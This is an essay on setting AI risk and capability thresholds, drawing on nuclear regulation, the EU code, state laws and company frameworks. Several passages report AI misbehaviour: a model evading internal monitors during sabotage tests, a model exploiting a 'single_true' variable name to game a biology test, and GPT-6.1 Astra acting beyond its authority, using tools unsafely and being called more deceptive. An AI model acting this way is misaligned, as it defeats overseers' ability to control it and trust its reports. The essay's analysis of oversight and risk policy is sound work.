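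Finally, AI changes much faster than reactors. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the Cybench tasks, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 percent. Crime changes quickly too. The average payment to affiliates of LockBit, a ransomware service, fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025. Murray and colleagues deal with AI progress by asking experts about abilities that no system has yet. This avoids repeating the study for each new release, but the method stops working once a system can solve the hardest task on the tests. The workshop experts wanted analysts to update an estimate whenever important evidence changes, such as when a much more capable system appears, but they doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

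### From certifying safety to finding weak assumptions

The evidence is weakest for using an estimate to certify that a system's total risk is acceptable. A regulator with a limit on added ransomware damage could get opposite answers from the human and simulated experts, whose estimates sometimes differed by a factor of ten or more. Jackson and colleagues add that many current methods give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm. A reliable lower bound could show that a system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough.

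The ransomware estimate may not even be a lower bound. It probably understates rare, enormous losses, which the researchers did not model separately. But they also assumed that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders don't respond, and both assumptions push the estimate up. Lewis and colleagues also could not tell whether the Reactor Safety Study's estimates were too high or too low.

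Ranking scenarios requires less accuracy, as it does with dams, but only if the errors affect every scenario about equally. They probably don't in the nine scenarios, because the narrow ranges given by the simulated experts lowered some totals more than others. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, so their answers can't confirm the order. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models with different assumptions and checking whether they agree on the order, even if their totals differ. Until someone does that for these scenarios, the ranking can reasonably guide what to study next, but it is a poor reason to ignore the lowest-ranked scenarios.

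Estimates can also help developers compare safeguards, although Murray and colleagues did not test any. Suppose AI doubles the number of ransomware gangs from 10 to 20 and raises their chance of getting into a network from 60 to 75 percent. Yearly damage rises from $102 million to $256 million. Identity checks that keep the 10 new gangs from using the AI would reduce the damage to $128 million. A filter that stops the AI from helping with break-ins would reduce it only to $205 million, so the identity checks look better.

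If the damage per attack is three times higher, all these figures triple and identity checks still reduce damage more than the filter. But if AI adds only one new gang, damage without safeguards is $141 million, and the filter reduces it to $113 million while identity checks reduce it only to $128 million. An error in the damage figure therefore doesn't change which safeguard is better, but an error in the number of new gangs can, and that number is one of the least certain inputs. Before choosing, a developer would need to learn more about whether AI brings in new criminals or mainly helps existing ones.

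These estimates are probably most useful now for finding the assumption that matters most. But when Murray and colleagues measured how much each of their four main quantities contributed to the uncertainty in the total, none stood out. The simulated experts' written reasons were more useful. On the number of gangs, the experts disagreed about whether would-be attackers lack technical skill, which AI could supply, or money and criminal contacts, which it could not.

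Defenders of AI risk estimates similarly argue that making even a weak estimate forces people to state reasoning that a verbal rating would hide, so others can identify the step they dispute. A diagram of the attack with written reasons would provide some of the same benefit without a misleading total, and Jackson and colleagues agree that building a risk model is useful even before anyone adds numbers. But people can catch some mistakes in numbers that they would miss in words. The expert whose estimate was a third of the baseline might instead have written that AI gives attackers "some help", and nobody would have noticed the inconsistency.

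The human experts also disagreed sharply about whether an AI system that is good at hacking would be good at negotiating a ransom. Some thought AI systems' skills used to improve together but now do so less reliably, because developers now train the systems more heavily on technical tasks. Neither of the two tests measures negotiation, so adding one that does would be a sensible next step.

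## Linking AI capability thresholds to risk thresholds

AI developers have to decide whether to release new models long before anyone can estimate the risk reliably. Most use capability thresholds, levels of measured AI ability that trigger safeguards or restrictions. Abilities are easier to test than risks, but a model below a capability threshold could still carry more risk than the public would accept. To address this, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed that a company or regulator first set a risk threshold, meaning a probability and severity of harm above which the risk is too high, and then use it to set the capability thresholds.

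### How the two tiers work

A company might decide that none of its AI systems may raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than 1 in 10,000. Analysts then build a risk model that traces the routes from a system's capabilities to the attack, much as an event tree traces the routes to core damage. They use it to find the capability level at which the added risk would exceed the limit without certain safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and a system that reaches it can go ahead only with those safeguards.

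Once a capability threshold is set, staff mostly compare test results with it, because test results are much less uncertain than risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues would also let the risk threshold inform individual release decisions, as a check in case a capability threshold is misplaced or out of date. For now, they don't want the risk threshold to determine any decision by itself. A company with good reasons to distrust a worrying risk estimate could leave its capability threshold unchanged. Exceeding the risk threshold might oblige the company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. The scheme is therefore risk-informed, and risk thresholds would get a more direct role only if the estimates improve.

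The best argument for the scheme is that it gives different dangers a common unit. Without one, a company could easily, without noticing, set its hacking threshold where the added risk is 1 in 1,000 and its biology threshold where it is 1 in 100,000. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for managers to see an estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

However, managers who can't move the limit have a reason to push the estimate down. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest having different people assess different steps of an attack, with one estimating the chance of acquiring a pathogen and another the chance of releasing it. Someone who sees only one step can't easily work out which estimate would get the model released.

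Choosing the limit is also hard. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion across industries and countries. A company that copied another industry's number could choose among limits that differ by up to a factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the limit, since most of the people harmed would be outside the company.

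### How far the nuclear comparison goes

NRC staff similarly worked backward from health objectives to core damage frequency (CDF), and Koessler and colleagues cite US nuclear regulation as a rare precedent for using risk goals indirectly. Both approaches use a model to convert a goal about harm into a measure that engineers can work with. In both cases, the measure was already in use. The CDF benchmark was older than its derivation, and AI companies had capability thresholds before Koessler and colleagues proposed deriving them from risk.

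The comparison fails in one basic respect because CDF is itself a probability per year. An AI capability threshold usually describes what a model can do, such as finding flaws in well-protected software, not how often anyone will use that ability to cause harm. The NRC's staff only needed to estimate what happens after core damage. An AI analyst also has to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, how skilled they are, and whether the safeguards will stop them.

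AI has no equivalent of core damage. Fires, floods and broken pipes all threaten a reactor's neighbors mainly by damaging the core, so one number, the frequency of core damage, covers them all. Attackers using AI can draw on many different combinations of abilities, and unlike a reactor accident, they can adapt by switching to another route when a developer blocks the first.

### From an allowed risk to a success rate

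A made-up case shows what the mapping requires. Suppose the AI system may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful attack. There are two attempts a year, and the safeguards fail to stop the system from helping in one attempt out of ten. If $R$ is the allowed added risk, $A$ the number of attempts a year, $s$ the share that gets past the safeguards and $\Delta p$ the increase in an attempt's chance of success when the system helps, then

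$$\Delta p \le \frac{R}{A \times s} = \frac{0.0001}{2 \times 0.1} = 0.0005.$$

The model may therefore raise an attempt's chance of success by at most 5 in 10,000. The answer depends heavily on the number of attempts:

| Attempts per year | Largest allowed increase in the chance of success |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 5 in 10,000 |
| 20 | 5 in 100,000 |

A tenfold error in either the number of attempts or the share that gets past the safeguards changes the limit tenfold. If both figures are ten times too low, the limit is a hundred times too loose. The experts in the ransomware study disagreed most about quantities such as the number of gangs. Estimates for biological attacks would probably be worse, because those attacks are very rare and ransomware is common.

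The formula also assumes that AI doesn't attract new attackers. Suppose an attempt without AI succeeds 1 percent of the time, and one extra person per century tries because he believes AI will help him. That adds an annual risk of $0.01 \times 0.01$, or 1 in 10,000, which uses up the whole allowance even if the safeguards block every request he makes. Testing the model's abilities would not reveal this risk.

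A limit on added risk also needs a defined baseline. Koessler and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether this should include AI systems already on the market. If each new release may add 1 in 10,000 to the risk left by the previous one, ten releases can add 1 in 1,000, much as small changes can add up at a nuclear plant. Including systems that competitors are expected to release would be worse, because each company could then justify a reckless release by citing the reckless releases it expects from others.

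Despite these problems, the calculation is useful in reverse. If a company's threshold allows a 1 percentage point increase in the chance that an attempt succeeds, the same assumptions imply an added risk of 2 in 1,000 a year. A company that doubts this figure would have to say which assumption is wrong.

### From a success rate to a test score

An increase of 5 in 10,000 is too small to measure directly. Even if the attack never succeeded without AI, testers would need about 6,000 consecutive failures with the model's help to be 95 percent confident that the chance of success was within the limit. They have to test individual steps instead and infer the overall increase from the results.

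Suppose the attack has a hard technical step, which novices complete 10 percent of the time, and all the other steps together succeed 1 percent of the time. The whole attack then succeeds 10 times in 10,000 attempts. A model that helps only with the technical step would add 5 successes per 10,000 attempts if it raised the success rate for that step from 10 to 15 percent.

The company still needs to know which test score corresponds to a 15 percent success rate. It could run trials in which 50 novices attempt a harmless version of the step with one model and 50 others attempt it with a stronger one. Suppose the first model scores 40 on a standard test and 6 of its users succeed, while the second scores 60 and 10 succeed. A straight line between these results puts 15 percent at a score of about 48. But 6 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 6 to 24 percent, so the right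 threshold could well be below 40 or above 60. A trial also can't show how the same people would do in secret, with worse equipment and more time.

Developers currently rely on expert opinion to link capability thresholds to risk thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the safety tests for the company's most capable broadly released model, includes four biology tests aimed at OpenAI's highest risk level, called Critical. In one, the model predicts how mutations change the behavior of a human protein. After internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, the company set an "indicative threshold" of 0.60 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. Astra scored 0.40 and also fell short of the thresholds on the other three tests.

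OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and admits that three of the four were difficult to choose. The thresholds are a reasonable way to use expert knowledge when no trial data exist. But the 14 experts helped choose a score, and the card doesn't link that score to a yearly probability of an attack. Experts with a different tolerance for risk might have chosen 0.50 or 0.70, and nobody could say how much that would raise or lower the risk.

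### What the EU code and company frameworks require

The EU comes closest to requiring developers to link capability thresholds to risk thresholds. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers must define measurable risk tiers for each major danger, based on what models can do. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. At least one tier must be one that the current model hasn't reached, and the developer must estimate when a future model will reach it.

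Developers must also justify how using the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, but they don't have to calculate how the tiers map to risk. The code separately requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm, and allows a verbal rating such as "moderate". It doesn't set a risk threshold. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose the level of risk they consider acceptable but must do so in advance, which stops them from adjusting it just before a release.

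The code also requires developers to leave a safety margin in case tests failed to bring out a model's full ability, the model improves after testing, or people get around its safeguards. The developer itself judges whether the risk is acceptable. If it decides the risk isn't acceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

The AI industry's position is close to that of Koessler and colleagues. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes capability thresholds as an effective compromise and risk thresholds as promising if robust estimation methods become available. It does not specify an acceptable level of risk or map capability thresholds to risk thresholds. It also describes an alternative, used by Meta, in which a developer starts from outcomes it considers intolerable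 and tests whether its model could uniquely enable a scenario leading to one of them. This keeps attention on the harm, but "uniquely" is a demanding condition, because a model that only makes an attack cheaper might not meet it.

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, and its standard for accepting the remaining risk is stated in words rather than numbers. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's main explanation of its decision to release Astra, contains neither a numeric risk threshold nor a mapping from capability thresholds to risk thresholds.

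Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved away from fixed triggers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy matched capability levels with the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk "at an acceptable level". The policy expressed acceptable risk in words rather than numbers, but Anthropic promised to pause if it reached the next capability level without the required safeguards.

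Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced much of this with a safety roadmap, recommendations for the whole industry and regular risk reports, with provisions for outside review. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps the same structure and has no section on a numeric risk limit. A mapping from capability to risk would fit naturally in a risk report, which addresses the danger more directly than a test score does. But unless a limit is set in advance, readers can't tell what finding would have stopped a release.

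Google DeepMind published a framework built on capability thresholds in 2024. Koessler and colleagues found that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly considered whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely the harm was. They saw no clear limit on the probability and severity of harm at any developer, so capability thresholds could not be derived from one. Two years later, Jackson and colleagues found that thresholds across the industry were still largely verbal or based on capabilities, which suggests that little has changed.

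### What the Critical finding decided for GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

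No single score settled the question. Astra got 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test built from 41 known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw recalled from training. OpenAI then assembled 20 flaws disclosed too recently to be in Astra's training data. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two unreported flaws.

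Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it built working attacks against both. OpenAI still had to decide whether these results showed that Astra could break into "many" critical systems. It decided that they did, which seems right and cautious, but a company that wanted to avoid the label could have asked for evidence from power grids or banks.

Once OpenAI had made the finding, its framework required stronger safeguards during development and before release. The company had already started to act on weaker evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary signs on August 18 that Astra might reach the level, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the protections.

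The threshold did not determine how strong the safeguards had to be. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 after concluding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". As evidence, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests designed to draw models into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

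These are large improvements, but they don't measure the remaining risk. If each trick had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who tried ten would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. OpenAI has other filters behind the model's refusals, so the real figure should be much lower. To turn that figure into a yearly risk, the company would also need to estimate how many capable attackers will keep trying. OpenAI added a warning about the second result to the system card on September 9, stating that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

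OpenAI also had to choose who could use which abilities. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced security work, including writing code to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable. A small group of testers gets access to these abilities first, and a program called Daybreak Blue is due to extend it to more defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Tighter filters would stop more attackers but also more defenders, and the Critical definition doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other.

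These choices would still have been hard under a risk threshold, but OpenAI would have had to state how many attacks it expected and how many it thought the safeguards would miss. Outside experts could then have challenged those figures. Currently, they can dispute the test results but have no estimate of the remaining risk to examine.

### How the link can break

Capability thresholds stop being useful when the tests for them become too easy for models. OpenAI retired two tests for High, the cyber level below Critical, because its models were scoring close to the maximum. It retired two biology tests for other reasons. In one, some versions of the model used a variable name containing "single_true" to work out how many correct answers to expect. The other graded the model's answers against another AI system's predictions instead of laboratory results.

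Each replacement test needs a new threshold, and the company could loosen the standard unnoticed when setting it. A fixed risk threshold would help, because analysts could calibrate the new test to the same level of risk as the old one. But they would have to repeat the trials each time, and the calibration would be no more precise than the trials.

Thresholds based on computing power become outdated even faster. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its strictest category if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The experts who led the drafting of the code had assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. Koessler and colleagues would use computing power only as a first filter to decide which models need closer testing.

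A second problem is that some risks come from a combination of abilities. Suppose an attack requires tricking an employee and then exploiting a software flaw, and each step succeeds 10 percent of the time, so the attack succeeds 1 percent of the time. Raising the success rate of either step to 15 percent brings the attack's success rate to 1.5 percent, and raising both brings it to 2.25 percent. If the limit is an increase of 1 percentage point, a model that raises both steps passes separate tests of persuasion and hacking but exceeds the limit when an attacker uses both abilities.

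When each hazard has its own risk limit, the total risk allowed is roughly the sum of those limits. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators once capped the risk from a rocket launch at 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, then later replaced these caps with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI company that allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 each for hacking, biological risks and loss of control would be accepting a total risk of roughly 3 in 10,000.

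A model's ability to do harm also doesn't show whether it will do so unprompted. OpenAI treats this as a separate danger from misuse, and the EU code lets developers include a model's tendencies in their tiers. A company that relies only on capability tests would give two equally skilled models the same rating, even if one regularly ignored its restrictions.

Finally, a company can count the same safeguard twice. In the worked example, the limit of 5 in 10,000 already assumes that safeguards stop nine attempts out of ten. Suppose a new model raises an attempt's chance of success by 5 in 1,000, ten times the limit. The company might argue that its filter blocks nine requests in ten, so the effective increase is only 5 in 10,000 and the model passes. But it has now used the filter once to set the limit and again to meet it. The true added risk is

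$$2 \times 0.1 \times 0.005 = 0.001,$$

or 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times what the company meant to allow. Testing the model's abilities with the safeguards switched off prevents this mistake, and OpenAI did so for some of Astra's biology tests.

Two safeguards can also fail from the same cause, as the reactor pumps did. OpenAI relies mainly on training Astra to respect its limits, and adds monitors that check its actions and written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI also found Astra better behaved overall than its predecessor. But a model whose training had failed badly enough for it to attempt sabotage without being told to might also try to hide its reasoning from the monitors.

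## Should AI risk numbers guide or bind

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra without publishing an estimate of the remaining risk. Researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about whether developers should have to produce such estimates and how much decisions should depend on them.

### Four positions

A binding limit would stop a release whenever the estimated risk was above a set number, as the Dutch limit stops new homes near hazardous sites. Such a limit is attractive because a company under commercial pressure can't argue its way around it. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) come close to endorsing one. They want governments and companies to set thresholds before a disaster happens, leave a margin for uncertainty, and accept thresholds that are "good, not perfect". They discuss writing thresholds into regulation,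 although they mix numbers with qualitative tests and draw no red lines themselves.

The best reply is in the same paper, where Raman and colleagues concede that for rare or new catastrophes, an estimate may give "a very broad plausible range" instead of a clear line. If the range runs from a tenth of the limit to ten times it, whoever picks the assumptions decides whether the model passes.

Koessler and colleagues would use risk numbers as guidance for now, mainly to set capability thresholds. This measures different dangers in a common unit without relying too heavily on weak estimates. But guidance works at the NRC because the staff can refuse an application, whereas an AI company that overrides its own guideline may not be accountable to anyone.

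OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum rely on capability thresholds without risk numbers, because developers can test a model's capabilities before release. Raman and colleagues respond that a capability threshold still implies a tolerance for risk. When OpenAI set its warning scores for biology tests, it accepted some unstated level of risk from models that score below them.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, oppose giving AI its own risk thresholds. They write about military and other safety-critical systems, for which engineers already have accepted failure rates, and argue that general-purpose AI models should have to meet the same rates. In their view, AI developers are weakening these standards by setting their own tolerance for risk and justifying it with a supposed arms race with China and speculative existential dangers.

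Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse developers of "safety revisionism", which means borrowing engineering terms and loosening their definitions. Traditionally, an engineer sets a target first and then writes a safety case, a structured argument that a system meets that target in a particular use. Google DeepMind's framework reverses the order by deriving a target from the safety case. Khlaaf and Myers West give safety integrity levels as an example of a proper target. A protective system at the lowest of the four levels may fail 1 to 10 percent of the times it is needed, and one at the highest only 0.001 to 0.01 percent. GPT-6 Astra complied with 8.5 percent of OpenAI's trick requests, so its refusals alone would reach only the lowest level. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's testers were trying to defeat the safeguard.

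This argument is convincing for an AI system that selects targets or runs an electrical substation, where engineers can define a failure and count how often it happens. It is less useful for the release of a general-purpose model, and Khlaaf and Myers West hold that nobody can assess safety without a specific use in mind. Their nuclear precedent is also weaker than they suggest. Chauncey Starr, the risk analysis pioneer they rely on, proposed capping a person's risk of death from nuclear power at 1 in 10,000 a year. The NRC's later objective for prompt death is 200 times stricter, and the commissioners have declined to make it binding.

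### Five nuclear principles and one AI release

The NRC's five principles for changes to a plant offer a way to test the guidance position. Suppose a company wants to replace its model with an update that is better at finding software flaws and can work for hours without a person approving each step. Its analysts estimate that the update adds 6 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion, with a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The guideline for a single release is 1 in 10,000. (All the figures are invented.)

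| Principle | AI equivalent | Does it exist? | Who checks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with regulations | Publish a safety framework and report on new models | Yes, in some state laws | State authorities, and outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
| Keep defense in depth | Several safeguards that don't fail together | In practice, but without a common rule on how many or how independent | Mainly the company |
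| Keep safety margins | A gap between the model's tested ability and the dangerous level | Yes, in the voluntary EU code | Mainly the company |
| Add little risk | A small added chance of catastrophe, compared with a guideline | Only as research methods, with no agreed guideline | No designated body |
| Monitor the effects | Misuse monitoring and incident reports | Yes, partly required by law | The company, and state agencies that receive reports |

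The update easily meets the first principle, because the company only has to publish the required documents and follow its own framework. A reactor owner would have to comply with detailed rules on cooling and power supply, among other things.

The new model is harder to justify under defense in depth. The old model stopped for approval before risky steps, whereas the new one's training determines when it asks. The company has removed an independent check, much as the owner in the pump example removed the automatic controls. The risk estimate may hardly change, since the analysts have little data on how often a human approver catches a mistake. A risk-informed regulator could still require a person to approve any attempt to log in to an outside system.

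Suppose experts consider a score of 60 on a hacking test dangerous and the updated model scores 52, which leaves a safety margin of 8 points. Outside testers then give the same model better tools, and it scores 58. The margin is now 2 points, and the company would have to explain why a skilled criminal couldn't get the model to 60.

The central risk estimate is below the guideline, but the top of the range is ten times the guideline. NRC staff would ask which assumption produces the high end. If that assumption is about how quickly criminals adopt the update, the company could release it to a small group first and monitor what happens.

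AI has an advantage over reactors in monitoring. Core damage is too rare at a single plant to estimate its rate by counting, but a company with millions of users can see within days how often people try to misuse a model. The company can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, though it can't recall one whose files people have already downloaded.

The reasoning behind four of the principles transfers fairly well to AI. The first is harder to transfer because nuclear risk numbers supplement a large body of mandatory engineering requirements, and AI has few such requirements.

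### What the laws and the White House accord require

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois' SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the California and New York laws, and parts of the EU AI Act, as requiring developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them; the Illinois law also requires independent verification.

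| | Thresholds | Outside audit | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Determine which developers the law covers | Not required | Published safety framework and transparency reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Not required | Published safety practices |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | Every year, from January 2028 | Framework, transparency reports and published audit results |
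| EU AI Act and its code | Computing power brings a model into the strictest category, and developers who follow the code define risk tiers | No equivalent of Illinois' annual audit | Under the code, developers justify how their tiers keep risk acceptable |
| White House accord | None | Outside auditor or evaluator, voluntarily | Reports to a committee of the company's board |

None of these appears to set a numeric limit on the probability of harm. SB 53, as enacted in 2025, does quantify severity, defining a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But "material" could mean a probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

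The thresholds in these laws mostly determine which developers the law covers, rather than how much risk it allows. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary" for this purpose. A model trained with enough computing power falls under the law, however safe or dangerous it is.

Illinois has the most demanding of the state laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, and that it requires auditors to check developers' compliance. Even if a company's framework is weak, an auditor could find that the company followed it perfectly. *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (Illinois Senate Republicans, 2026) adds that developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone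 is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and report to an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not name a common auditor or specify a testing method. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) calls the accord corporate self-policing. The text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, leaves open whether "it may make sense to codify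 these steps" later.

Congress had not changed this by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the main federal attempts to override state AI laws were executive actions. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover developers who train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced in July, it would have barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the new version would require audits where AI systems help build their successors. Neither description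 of the bill mentions a numeric risk limit.

### A floor of fixed requirements

Lawmakers could write some deterministic requirements for AI, such as protection against model theft, without estimating any probabilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes five security levels defined by RAND, a research organization. At the third level, a company could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees from stealing a model. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached it. A law could require that level for every model above a certain capability. It could also require tests with the safeguards switched off, or human approval before a model acts on outside systems.

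Existing law may already set some minimum safety requirements for AI companies. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards carry legal force in the US because courts judge negligence by reasonable practice. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved, so following common practice was no defense. An AI company that skipped a cheap, well-known safeguard could be found negligent for the same reason. However, courts usually rule after the harm, and the victims would have to show that the missing safeguard caused it. Kierans and colleagues also recognize that a catastrophe could cost more than any industry can pay.

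Others would keep minimum requirements low for now. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A rule about a particular filter could be obsolete within a year, but requirements for security or independent testing would probably last longer. Transparency alone lets the public see a company meeting a weak standard but doesn't require a stronger one.

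The lack of fixed requirements can also be an argument for a numeric limit. NRC staff made this argument for including the health objectives in Part 53, and AI has far fewer fixed requirements than reactors do under that rule. On this view, even a rough limit is better than none, because engineers may need decades to write a proper rulebook.

A rough limit helps only if the regulator decides which part of the range must meet it. If the limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to the central estimate, the invented update passes despite the missing human check. If it applies to the top of the range, the update fails by a factor of ten, and a much safer model might also fail if analysts know little about it. Using the top of the range would make the company prove its case, which the NRC failed to make the plant's owner do at Davis-Besse. It could also amount to a ban on new models until the estimates improve,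 and any supporters who welcome that should defend it as a ban.

### Who would exercise the judgment

If risk numbers only guide a decision, someone still has to use their judgment to make it. Starr thought that in a democracy the experts' role ends once they have measured the risk, and Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers now both measure the risk and make the decision. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, also favors democratic processes for the important choices about frontier AI, though OpenAI still makes its own release decisions.

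The accord gives a role to auditors and board members, but the company picks both. The Illinois emergency management agency that will receive the risk summaries may not have specialists who can scrutinize a model of cyberattacks. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's flexibility favored the plant's owner even though the agency had its own engineers and could order a shutdown. An AI developer has more discretion than that owner had, because it writes both the guideline and the estimate.

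The federal government's own review began with an executive order in June 2026. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that officials finished a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models in August but declined to publish it. It also reports that the administration used export controls in June to force two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, out of public access. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked the president in September to release the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes discontent among smaller developers, which is understandable because a company can't design for a standard it hasn't seen.

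### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original news report did not name. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks, so OpenAI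 had to weigh persistence against restraint.

The press reports give no risk number and no score for "the bar". OpenAI seems to have made a cautious decision without a published limit, which counts against the idea that only a binding number can stop a release. But another company with the same results could have released its model, and outsiders can't tell how far OpenAI's model fell short. If OpenAI releases a revised version, outsiders also won't know whether the model has improved or the company has lowered the bar.

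A number for the model's behavior would have helped with this. Suppose OpenAI had announced in advance that it would not release a model that exceeded its authority in more than 2 of every 1,000 test tasks, and GPT-6.1 Astra had done so in 6 of every 1,000. In 5,000 tasks, that would be 30 violations when the limit allowed 10, a difference too large to be due to chance. Anyone could then compare the next version with the same limit.

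An estimate of the yearly chance of catastrophe would probably have added less. Nobody knows how often an unauthorized action leads to serious harm, so the estimate could easily have fallen below a limit, and a manager eager to release the model could have cited it. Testers can measure how often a model exceeds its authority, as inspectors can measure a radiation dose, but not the chance of a catastrophe.

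### Between a guideline and a limit

A regulator could treat a risk number as a presumption, as EPA does with benzene. If the top of the estimated range were above 1 in 10,000, the company could not release the model unless it published its reasons for doing so, and the regulator would have to accept or reject them in writing. For the invented update, the company might restore human approval for risky steps and show that this cuts the top of the range from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 10,000. It would still have to explain why the remaining excess is acceptable. An estimate below 1 in 10,000 would not guarantee approval, because the fixed requirements would still apply.

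The duty to explain fits a recommendation by Kierans and colleagues that companies document how they trade risks off and why. It is harder to find someone with the power to refuse deployment, and without that power a presumption does little more than ask companies for a written explanation. Lau and colleagues mention that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

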